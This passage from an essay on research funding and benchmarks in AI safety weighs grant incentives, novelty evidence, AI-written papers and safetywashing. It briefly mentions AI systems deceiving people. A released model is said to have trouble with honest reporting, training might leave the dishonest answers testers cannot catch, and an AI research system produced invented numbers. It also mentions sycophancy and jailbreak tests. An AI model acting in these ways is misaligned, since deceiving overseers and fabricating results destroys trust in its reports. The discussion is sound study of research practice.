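The numbers from the selection model can also justify rewarding visible results. Suppose every grant costs the same and an easy success is worth 1. An easy project is worth 0.9 on average. A hard project is worth 0.2 times the value of a hard success, so it is the better bet only if a hard success is worth more than 4.5 easy ones. A funder who thinks a hard success is worth only three easy ones should fund the easy work.

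The threshold depends on what the projects cost and whether a failure produces anything useful. If a hard project costs twice as much as an easy one, a hard success has to be worth 9 easy ones. If the two cost the same, but a failed hard project usually produces a useful account of what doesn't work, worth 0.25 of an easy success, the threshold drops to 3.5.

People who expect advanced AI to endanger everyone's lives would say that a solution to a central problem is worth thousands of small improvements, far more than the threshold of 4.5. But the example's 0.2 chance of success is invented too, and if the real chance per grant were 1 in 1,000, the threshold would be 900. Neither side can measure the value or the chance, which is a large part of why the dispute goes on. The renewal rule in the example doesn't take either into account. It brings the easy share to 95% after two rounds whether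 a hard success is worth 2 easy ones or 2,000. A portfolio full of easy projects is therefore poor evidence of whether the funder has chosen well or badly.

Averages can mislead a funder who is deciding where the next grant goes. The fortieth improvement on the same robustness test is probably worth less than the first. Additional projects on hard problems are also worth less if few people can make progress on them. Wentworth thinks that most newcomers lack the skill, so on his view another fifty hard projects run by ordinary researchers would each have less than a 0.2 chance of success.

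In the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) argue that AI is advancing quickly and that research without agreed methods can't yet absorb many people. They consider the machine-learning community unusually good at solving technical problems, so they want to bring its working habits to safety, alongside more theoretical approaches. They ask for tractable work that has a chance of a very large effect, which most small benchmark gains don't have. They also criticise people who judge a method only by how it would fare in the extreme case, since this rules out useful work in favour of intractable problems. They add that even tractable safety research should not speed up AI capabilities in the name of safety.

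Feedback is the strongest of the other usual arguments for tractable work. Someone who gets a result every few months quickly finds out which ideas are wrong, while someone reasoning about systems that don't exist yet can be wrong for years without noticing. The argument that easy results are partial progress holds if they fit into a larger solution. Wentworth replies that this requirement is hard to meet when nobody has designed the solution, and that most people who make the argument have done nothing to meet it. The argument that tractable work trains students holds only to the extent that they learn more from finishing a project than from failing at a harder one. That seems likely for a first project and less likely for a fourth.

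Work that nobody measures can also stray from its goal. Researchers may keep polishing a theory because they enjoy it, and a funder who has given up counting papers may renew grants for whoever is most persuasive in conversation. Someone replying to Wentworth pointed out that if good work shows no results for years, it is hard to decide whom to fund or to convince others to help pay for it.

Failure does carry some information, though, and a funder can use it. Suppose that half of the hard projects are workable, with a 0.4 chance of a result per grant, and the other half are hopeless. The average is still 0.2. After one failure, the chance that a given project is workable falls from 50% to 38%, and after two it falls to 26%. The value a hard success needs in order to justify another grant rises from 4.5 easy ones to 6, and then to 8.5. A funder who put the value at 7 would renew after one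 failure but not after two. After a success, the required value drops to 2.25, which is a good reason to favour projects that have shown something. (With these two types of project, the easy share in the earlier table would be 91% after two rounds, a little below 95%, because the hard projects that survive the first round are all workable ones.)

### Problems that company leaders can't see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, doubts the assumption made so far that an easy success is always worth something. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI system while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may release the system anyway. He argues that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value from the standpoint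 of catastrophic risk, because solving them removes the reasons for delay that leaders recognise and brings the release of powerful systems closer while illegible problems remain unsolved.

If Dai is right and an easy success is worth less than nothing, the 4.5 threshold disappears, because any hard success is better than an easy one. But a problem can be legible without being tractable, since leaders might understand a danger perfectly well and still have no way to test for it. The problems in Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, are far from having benchmarks. They include the concentration of power after advanced AI arrives, the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems that are competent at philosophy. He admits he feels some hopelessness about making all of them clear to the people who matter.

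Dai's argument depends on leaders holding a system back when they can see a problem with it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but then released a successor that still had trouble with honest reporting. One reply to Dai predicted such releases, saying that competition might push companies to deploy a system even after someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If so, solving legible problems would bring the release forward by less than Dai fears, and would make the released system safer.

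Other commenters accepted more of the argument. One pointed out that problems become legible by degrees, so working on a half-understood problem may be a good way to make people notice it. Another came close to Dai's view but wasn't much worried about unfounded confidence. One version of this worry raised in the discussion is that people can solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse. For example, training might remove the dishonest answers that testers can catch and leave the ones they can't. A score alone won't show how a team got its result, so the method is worth examining too.

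### When papers become cheap

All of these models treat a visible result as something that takes real work to produce. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI systems can do most of the writing and much of the reviewing of a paper. In its model, an author chooses between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work whose reception is less certain. A reviewer chooses between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on superficial signs of quality such as polish and a familiar structure. People gradually shift towards whichever choice has been rewarded more. Humans and AI systems can each choose either option in either role.

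Liu and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrative. An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Producing any paper subtracts 0.1 if it is acceptance-oriented and 0.2 if it is exploratory. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and proxy reviewers do the reverse. If all reviewing is careful, the average net value to an author is 0.45 for an exploratory paper and 0.35 for an acceptance-oriented one. The two values are equal when a quarter of reviews are proxy reviews, and above that share authors have a reason to switch to acceptance-oriented work. Reviewers prefer proxy assessment once more than half of authors are aiming at acceptance, because those authors add to the reviewing load.

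The same rules can therefore produce two stable communities, one where most people explore and review carefully and another where authors write for reviewers who skim. In the second, neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing alone. A careful reviewer does extra work for little reward, and an author who explores faces reviewers who reject exploratory papers.

Both communities accept 65% of submissions, so counting papers doesn't distinguish them. If an exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 in the first community and 0.39 in the second, or 40% less. But when Liu and colleagues raise the value of an acceptance-oriented paper from 0.6 to 1.2, the second community produces more value per submission (0.78) than the first, although nobody in the model behaves differently. As in the 4.5 calculation, the value of a paper is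 set outside the model and can't be inferred from how authors and reviewers behave.

AI reduces the effort needed to write acceptance-oriented papers. If that effort fell from 0.1 to 0.02, authors would start to switch when only 5% of reviews were proxy reviews. Liu and colleagues also model a case in which acceptance-oriented authors produce two papers in the time an explorer takes to produce one. Writing for acceptance then yields 0.70, against 0.45 for exploring, even when every reviewer is careful, so the community of explorers is no longer stable. Each author ends up with twice as many accepted papers, but at 0.6 per paper, the total value to science rises by only 20%. A funder who judged progress by the number of accepted papers would badly overestimate it.

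Some of the papers may be worthless. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of the AI Scientist, an early system from the company Sakana that takes a project from idea to manuscript. Five of its twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. They also cite a 2026 audit that tested how well a checker could spot flaws in AI-run research. The checker was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, and 81.5% of the time when it also had records of how the system had done the work. A funder that wants to keep using papers as evidence could ask for those records at renewal. But someone would have to read them, and ICLR alone received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026.

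In the simulation, remedies have to be large. Once the second community has settled in, outside experts would have to review more than three quarters of submissions carefully to guarantee that authors return to exploring. Paying reviewers for careful work also succeeds if the payment exceeds 0.2, a fifth of what an acceptance is worth to an author. A temporary payment can be enough, because careful reviewing sustains itself once enough reviewers do it. In a test that started with 80% of authors writing for acceptance and 80% of reviews done by proxy, a payment of 0.3 had to last 43 units of the model's time, and nobody knows how many years that would be.

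## Evidence from other sciences on funding rules and risk-taking

If Manso's model is right, scientists will try riskier ideas when their funder tolerates early failure and rewards later success. Medicine and biology are good fields to test this in, because funders with very different rules support similar scientists there.

### Long awards that tolerate failure

Manso tested the theory with two other economists in *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds people rather than projects. Its investigators get about five years of funding and can change direction without asking, and their first review is fairly lenient. Those it drops get a further period of support to wind down their work. A standard NIH grant funds a particular project, usually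 for three to five years, and its renewal depends more heavily on results.

The study covers 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the NIH group so that its record before the appointments resembled the HHMI group's. They estimate that HHMI support raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number among the 1% most cited by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

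The rise in flops is weak evidence of bolder research, because flops grew no faster than total output and the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The shift in subject matter is better evidence. After their appointment, HHMI investigators moved further from their old topics than the comparison group did, judging by the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical papers.

The study's main weakness is that HHMI didn't choose its investigators at random. Its selectors look for people about to do something important, and they may have seen promise that the weighting couldn't capture. HHMI also gives its investigators more money and prestige, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect comes from patience. A safety funder that only lengthened its grants shouldn't expect twice as many major papers.

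In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered American academics hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants increased stated willingness to take risks, but only among academics with tenure. Both longer and larger grants made respondents less concerned with speed. The effects were small, and most respondents would give up very little grant money for a longer grant. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably matters more for who applies than for what the winners do, which fits Wentworth's emphasis on selection. Because the grants were hypothetical, the answers may not predict behavior, especially for researchers who have never had seven years of secure funding and may not know how they would use it.

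The result for tenured staff matters for AI safety because many grants in the field go to people early in their careers who still need papers to get a job.

### Before and after tenure

Tenure works like an award with no end date, so it offers further evidence of how security affects researchers. In a 2025 study, Tripodi, Wang, Jones and colleagues followed the publications of more than 12,000 American professors in 15 disciplines. Output rose steeply in the years before the tenure decision and peaked just before it. Afterwards, output stayed high in laboratory-based fields, such as biology and chemistry, and fell substantially in others, such as mathematics and sociology.

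Professors also did more novel work after tenure, as the critics would predict. But they had fewer hits, which Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* describes as papers among the 5% most cited in their subfield and year. Their most-cited paper also tended to come before tenure. Ageing alone is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers also compared people at the same career stage who had received tenure in different years. But tenure changes more than job security, since newly tenured professors often take on committee and administrative work. The study also can't show what professors who were refused tenure would have done with it.

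HHMI investigators produced more hits when they got security, while tenured professors produced fewer, possibly because HHMI investigators still face a review and have money to run a large laboratory, whereas tenure removes the main review and brings no research budget. This would fit Manso's contract, which still pays for later success. The two studies used different methods on different people, so the contrast is only suggestive.

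### How reviewers score unfamiliar ideas

A scientist with a bold idea usually has to get it past reviewers. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. It offered $2,500 to each of the best 12 and led to a second round with $1 million in seed grants. The experimenters recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's names.

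A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. The experimenters measured novelty as the fraction of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and ranked the proposals by that fraction.

Other things being equal, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones, where the average score was 5.7. The standard error was 0.64, so the likely range is roughly 1.4 to 3.9 points. This estimate assumes that scores changed steadily with novelty, but they rose with a little novelty, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

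An earlier version of the work, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), reports a milder-sounding result, that a proposal one standard deviation more novel than another would rank 4.5 percentile points lower on average. That is about seven places among 150 proposals, enough to keep many applicants from winning when there are only 12 prizes.

Boudreau and colleagues couldn't randomise how novel each proposal was, only who read it, so the novel proposals may have been worse in other ways. To account for this, they adjusted for topic, length and the applicant's publications and citations. They had those details only for applicants from the host university, so the 2.67 figure comes from 689 of the 2,130 scores. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that very novel ideas really do turn out worse on average.

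Boudreau and colleagues' other main result, that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, has firmer support because reviewers were randomly assigned. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Specialists seem to notice more faults. This could hurt a small field such as hidden-goal detection if specialists judge its proposals while more distant reviewers judge its rivals'. But Boudreau and colleagues also cite a study of NIH committees, where proposals that cited a committee member were more likely to win. Those reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together, as many grant panels do.

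The novelty penalty supports the critics' worry, but it is also a problem for their explanation. These reviewers saw no names or publication lists, so they can't have marked down novel proposals because the applicants had too few papers. A funder who abolished publication lists would probably still see the penalty. Adding reviewers wouldn't remove it either if they all lean the same way. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so a funder can't find novel proposals by looking for split votes. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching reviewers about the problem, or giving them a novelty score alongside each proposal.

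### Novel papers take years to get cited

A novel project that gets funded and published can still look like a failure when its grant comes up for renewal. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted citations over 15 years to 661,643 research articles published in 2001 across all scientific fields. They called a paper novel if its reference list paired two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and they gave more weight to pairs of very different journals. About 89% of papers had no new pairs. They classed the top 1% in each field by novelty as highly novel and the other novel papers as moderately novel.

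One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a tissue slicer inside an electron microscope to photograph a block of brain tissue layer by layer. Nine of the 171 journal pairs in its references were new, and all nine included a materials science journal. The method later helped researchers map connections between nerve cells, but the paper didn't reach the most-cited 1% in biology until 2012.

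Over the full 15 years, a highly novel paper had 57% higher odds than a comparable ordinary one of reaching the most-cited 1% in its field. If an ordinary paper's chance is 1%, that means a chance of about 1.6%, so nearly all highly novel papers still miss. They were also more likely to end up in the least-cited tenth, with 15% higher odds of landing there than in the middle of the range. A funder who looked at citations early would see almost none of the upside:

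| Years of citations counted | Highly novel papers in the top 1% | Moderately novel papers in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Less often than ordinary papers | Less often |
| 3 | No clear difference | Less often |
| 4 | More often | Less often |
| 5–8 | More often | No clear difference |
| 9–15 | More often | More often |

In the invented grant from earlier sections, a paper accepted in September 2028 would have had about six months to collect citations before the team applied for renewal in March 2029. If the same pattern holds in machine learning, a highly novel paper would look worse than average at that point.

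Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but no clear advantage within their own. A panel drawn from the applicant's own field would therefore have difficulty seeing the influence of such papers. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable papers, so a funder who counts publications in prestigious journals would undervalue them too.

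The study is observational and covers only published work. Its measure of novelty is also biased towards successful ideas. To exclude trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years, which leaves out ideas that nobody took up. They checked whether their main results depended on this choice. But a funder deciding on a proposal doesn't yet know whether anyone will take up the idea, so the real odds are probably worse than the published ones.

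### Australia's publication formula

In the 1990s Australia funded universities partly by the number of papers they published, and researchers still disagree about the effects. The formula also counted graduate students and research income. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it. The reward for a paper could therefore reach the person who wrote it, which makes this closer to a direct payment for output than any of the grants above.

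In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler found that Australia's share of papers in a large citation index had risen by 25% in a decade. Meanwhile, its citation impact fell from sixth to tenth among 11 rich countries between 1988 and 1993. She blamed funding that rewarded the number of papers with little regard for their quality. The case became a standard warning against paying for publications.

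The dates don't fit well. By Butler's own account, universities first received money under the formula in the mid-1990s, after the fall to tenth place. They may have changed their behaviour in anticipation, and she notes that the gap to ninth place kept widening.

van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with a longer run of data and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia increased both its share of papers and their quality after the reforms, and they had trouble finding the decline even when they reconstructed Butler's data. If paying for output had any effect on quality, they argue, it was a good one. Butler published a reply saying that they had misunderstood the Australian context.

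Neither side can observe what would have happened in Australia without the formula. Quality might have risen because of the payments, despite them, or for an unrelated reason such as more international collaboration. There is a similar dispute over Norway, whose formula gives more weight to better publication outlets. Other researchers had concluded that it worked better than Australia's, but *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that their own evidence contradicts this.

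The Australian case is therefore weak support for the critics, even though it is one of their best-known examples. Butler's figures also don't show that Australian researchers gave up hard problems for easy ones, even if she is right about quality.

### Careless methods can spread without cheating

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes how rewarding output could lower quality over time. Its main result comes from a computer simulation in which 100 labs test hypotheses and publish the positive results. Labs differ in how hard they try to avoid mistakes. Old labs die off, and the labs with the most publications produce new ones that copy their methods with small variations.

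Two formulas drive the result. If W is a lab's power, meaning its chance of detecting a true effect, and e is its effort, then its rate of false positives is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

and its chance of testing a new hypothesis in a given period is

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

More effort therefore means fewer false positives but slower work. The table applies the formulas to two labs with a power of 0.8, in a field where one hypothesis in ten is true.

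| Over 1,000 periods | Careful lab (e = 75) | Careless lab (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested | 625 | 1,000 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| True findings published | 50 | 80 |
| False findings published | 28 | 600 |
| Share of findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes nearly nine times as many papers, so its methods spread. It even publishes more true findings, but readers can't tell them from the 600 false ones. When Smaldino and McElreath added replication attempts, with penalties for labs whose results failed to replicate, the decline slowed but didn't stop.

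"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" also reports that real studies in the social and behavioural sciences had an average power of only about 24% to detect small effects, with no improvement over some 60 years. This is consistent with the paper's simulation, but it doesn't show that the reward for publishing caused the low power. In the simulation, labs' only reason to be careful is the penalty for results that fail to replicate, whereas real scientists also care about being right, and colleagues often know whose results to trust.

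In machine learning, the effort in this model would correspond to repeating a training run several times or tuning a rival's method as carefully as one's own. Both take time and tend to make a new method look less impressive. If publication counts discourage such care, they damage robustness research as much as work on hidden goals, so people who think tractable problems deserve most of the money should worry too.

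### Drawing lots

Review scores are noisy. In the medical school experiment, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. Some funders have concluded that panels can't reliably separate proposals of similar quality, so they choose among them at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. The British Academy has used a lottery to choose among qualifying applications for its small research grants since 2022.

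Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 20. It funds the top 10, draws another 10 at random from the next 30, and rejects the rest. A proposal ranked 35th, which an ordinary panel would have rejected, now has a one in three chance of funding. A proposal ranked 15th drops from certain funding to the same one in three chance, and one ranked 70th is still rejected. The lottery therefore helps an unusual idea only if reviewers place it in the middle group. A novelty penalty of up to 2.67 points may keep the strangest proposals out of the draw.

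Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants for Explorer Grants. Of those who replied, 63% supported using a lottery for these grants, and support was higher among those who had won. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. The survey covered fairness and effort, so it can't show whether the lottery led anyone to propose a bolder project.

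A lottery would make the effects of funding easier to study, because the winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance. A funder could follow both groups for some years to see what the money changed. The HHMI comparison lacks this random assignment. The draw would have to be large, though, because a typical safety programme might have only ten winners, and one unusually successful project could swing the result.

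### Applying the results to AI safety grants

The reviewer experiment is probably the easiest to apply to AI safety. Much like those medical researchers, an NSF panel reading a proposal on hidden goals has to judge an unfamiliar idea on paper before anyone has tried it. But the experiment covers one competition at one university, and the reviewers scored proposals for impact on patients or research. A programme that tells reviewers it wants strange ideas might get different scores.

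The findings on grant length are harder to apply to AI safety. HHMI gave researchers five years, compared with the three to five years of NIH grants. Some safety researchers rely on six-month grants, and none of these studies tests a move from six months to two years. Such a move might have a larger effect than going from four years to five, because six months is too short for almost any uncertain project. It might also have no effect, if a two-year grant still ends before a hard problem shows results.

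Machine learning moves faster than biology, so a novel paper might win recognition in one year instead of four. But a method for inspecting today's models may be out of date by the time anyone appreciates it. Wang and colleagues studied journal articles, and much machine learning research appears at conferences, so their findings can't settle whether recognition would come soon enough.

The larger limitation is that most of these studies measure whether researchers avoid unfamiliar problems, while the critics fear that they avoid hard ones. A paper that borrows a technique from ecology to improve a spam filter could score high on a measure of new combinations, while a mathematician who spends six years on a central alignment problem but cites the same few journals as everyone else would score zero. Unfamiliar problems and hard problems overlap, but nobody has measured by how much.

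None of the studies measures whether the neglected work was more valuable. Citations record how much attention a paper got from other scientists. In medicine, people can eventually compare that attention with patients' health. For research on hidden goals in AI systems, the corresponding test would be whether the research prevented a failure, and citations are a poor substitute for that.

A funder could still test, at modest cost, whether longer awards lead researchers to take on harder problems. It could choose its winners as usual, then randomly give half of them two years of funding and half four, with the same amount per year. Outside experts who didn't know which group a researcher was in could then judge how hard a problem each had taken on. The longer awards would cost twice as much in total, but both groups would have the same budget for the first two years, and any difference in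 the problems they chose would come from knowing how long the money would last.

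## How benchmarks turn safety questions into publishable scores

The medical researchers in those studies could wait years for citations to show whether an idea was any good, but AI researchers can often show a score within days. This is largely due to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which from the mid-1980s organised most of its speech and language research around tests that several teams took at once. DARPA officials could then see progress without judging the science themselves.

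### A funder that wanted proof of progress

DARPA used to fund research without asking for scores. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Older professors remembered the agency providing "patient money" that required no deliverables. Teams presented small demonstrations, which people judged by how surprising they were.

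The approach depended on trust, which the field lost. *Why HLT Works* (2015), a talk by the linguist Mark Liberman, describes this loss by focusing on John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team behind the first transistor. Pierce chaired a committee that reported on machine translation in 1966, and in 1969 he published a letter criticizing speech recognition. The letter damaged funding, and in the mid-1970s DARPA stopped funding such research for about ten years.

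Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne with restarting funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. They believe no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. If they are right, there would have been very little research without scores, rather than freer research.

Researchers call Wayne's approach the common task method. Several teams work on the same problem with the same data and agree in advance how to score the results. In speech recognition, for example, a referee can play each system a recording of 1,000 words and count the mistakes. If the best system makes 120 mistakes one year and 90 the next, an official who knows nothing about phonetics can see the improvement. DARPA first wanted such tests partly to protect against fraud, and they also helped teams learn from each other.

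In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and publication data to argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after the field let outsiders set its goals, and largely for that reason. This is probably the best historical argument for funding measurable work, since it contradicts the common belief that science needs freedom from outside goals to advance.

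Koch and Peterson also link benchmarks to a narrowing of the field, which settled on building ever larger deep learning models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of data, and neglected other approaches. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes their explanation that when only a record score earns a prestigious publication, improving a proven method is the safest choice. But they also credit large datasets and better computers with the rise of deep learning. Other methods may have faded mainly because they worked less well, so the history can't show how much of the narrowing came from benchmarks.

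Benchmarks later spread beyond teams with government contracts. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Recht describe how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers trained a system on one part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, which let them rank methods without a referee.

### The life of a benchmark

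Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, a fault called sycophancy. An invented benchmark for it might go through six steps:

1. The researchers choose a proxy, something they can measure in place of what they care about. Here it is whether the chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user claims to believe a wrong one.
2. They fix the data and the metric: 500 questions, and the percentage of correct answers that survive.
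3. They test existing chatbots and publish the best result, 62%, as a baseline.
4. Other teams beat it, with 71%, then 78%, then 85%.
5. Scores reach 97% and the benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good methods from better ones.
6. Someone publishes a harder benchmark, in which the user argues for ten messages, and scores start low again.

Most of the original question is lost at the first step. The 500 questions all have right answers and a business plan doesn't, so the chatbot may still praise a terrible plan even if it scores well. Most of the papers come from the fourth step, where a team can start work immediately because it already has data, a metric and a score to improve on. That is a large advantage for the doctoral student in the invented grant, who has about ten months to get a result.

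The later papers may not show much. At a score of 90% on 500 questions, chance can move the result about 2.6 points either way, so a rise from 90% to 91% could easily be luck. Comparing two chatbots question by question can detect smaller differences, but readers can't do that from a table of overall scores.

Safety researchers have been quick to create new benchmarks. Version 1.1 of *AISafetyBenchExplorer* lists 195, of which 57 appeared in 2023, about four times as many as in 2022. The number of new benchmarks fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Only seven of the 195 are in the catalogue's "Popular" tier, which is reserved for community standards and heavily cited tests.

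Upkeep is poor by comparison. The catalogue lists 137 of the 195 benchmarks (70%) as having stale code repositories on GitHub, where most researchers share software. It also lists 96 stale datasets on Hugging Face, a similar site for AI models and data. A stale repository isn't always abandoned, since a fixed set of questions may need no changes for years. But a maintainer has to act if the questions leak into the training data of new models or the code stops working. Publication metrics reward the paper that announces a benchmark and give little credit for such repairs. This may be why so many go undone, though the catalogue doesn't record why maintainers stopped.

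Scores with the same name can also mean different things. A high refusal rate is good on a benchmark of harmful requests but bad on a benchmark of harmless ones, so a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second. NESSiE, one of the benchmarks in the catalogue, addresses this by pairing the two tests. A model passes only if it withholds information from people who shouldn't have it and gives it to people who should, so a model that refuses everything never passes.

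### Demands from reviewers

Some researchers aim for record benchmark scores because reviewers expect it, but this varies by field. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, which publicly rank AI models by benchmark score or user vote. All three who worked in NLP said reviewers expect a comparison with the best current models, and one called this "a tradition". Another researcher said reviewers sometimes asked why a paper hadn't used larger models, which a university couldn't afford to run.

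The two researchers who study how people use computers felt no such pressure, because their field accepts papers that used older models. The two who worked on computer systems and privacy didn't feel it either, as reviewers there care more about formal proofs. Five of the eight researchers interviewed had barely heard of leaderboards beforehand. Computer science as a whole therefore doesn't have the benchmark culture that critics describe, though some of its largest fields may.

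Interviews with eight people, mostly doctoral students, can't establish how common any of this is. The interviews also didn't cover AI safety as a separate field. But safety papers about language models often go to the same conferences as NLP papers, so the researchers who write them probably face similar demands.

One NLP researcher looked for new topics that leaderboards don't cover, rather than compete on saturated benchmarks. If many researchers do this, saturation pushes some of them towards neglected questions. But it will push them to study hidden goals only if they can find a way to publish on a problem that has no leaderboard.

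### Measuring whether safety scores measure safety

A benchmark with "safety" in its name can still mainly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*, the term they use for presenting general capability gains as safety progress. For example, a company could train a larger model, see its score rise on a truthfulness test and announce that the model is safer.

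Ren and colleagues first built a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

They then reduced the 12 columns to one number per model using principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as much as possible, called the first principal component. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, the result for model i is

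capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the set, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. One number can summarise the 12 capability benchmarks fairly well because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Their average correlation was 67.5%. If every pair had that correlation, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%, of the variation, which is close to the 70.8% that Ren and colleagues found.

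Finally, they ran the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated the capabilities correlation, the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of scores. This compares only the order of the models. With n models and a difference in rank d for each one, and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here is how it works with five invented models:

| Model | Capability rank | Truthfulness rank | Attack-resistance rank |
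|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For truthfulness, only B and C have ranks that differ from their capability ranks, by one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. For attack resistance, the squared differences add up to 36, so the correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, or −80%. In this example, a company could climb the truthfulness ranking just by making its model more capable, but doing so would probably hurt its attack-resistance rank.

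A rank correlation doesn't show how much scores change. If each more capable model beat the last by a hundredth of a point, the correlation would still be 100%. Ren and colleagues also looked at the slope, and they consider a benchmark most open to abuse when both the correlation and the slope are high.

### Fairness and jailbreak tests did better than expected

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, have a correlation of 81.5%. Several well-known safety benchmarks came close to that or exceeded it:

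| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Language puzzles written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Group differences in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
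| CrowS-Pairs | American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix | −28.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Stereotyped guesses when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A jailbreak is wording that tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Two sets of jailbreaks had negative correlations with capability, of −31.4% and −42.8%. By this measure, several benchmarks for bias and deliberate attacks measured something that capability alone didn't provide, while the two that researchers use for scalable oversight looked like ordinary capability tests.

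This complicates the critics' view of fairness and robustness as the easy, less useful side of safety research, but it addresses only one of their criticisms. The correlations don't show whether the work is incremental, because a fairness benchmark can be independent of capability and still attract a long series of papers with tiny gains.

Results varied within each area too. A second version of BBQ, which gives the model the facts it needs to answer, had a correlation of 76.8%. Its designers meant it as a comparison for the ambiguous version, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented it as a safety result. ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary image accuracy, while a test that deliberately alters the pixels had a correlation of −41.8%. ANLI may once have measured robustness separately from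 capability, since the best models of its day got its examples wrong, but newer models no longer failed on them in the same way.

The high correlations for GPQA and QuALITY don't invalidate the oversight methods that researchers test on them. An oversight experiment can keep the model fixed and use the questions only as material for testing whether a person judges the model's answers better with help than without. Ren and colleagues reply that conventions such as keeping the model fixed are weak, because once a score becomes popular, someone will raise it by making the model more capable.

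### A small change in the metric

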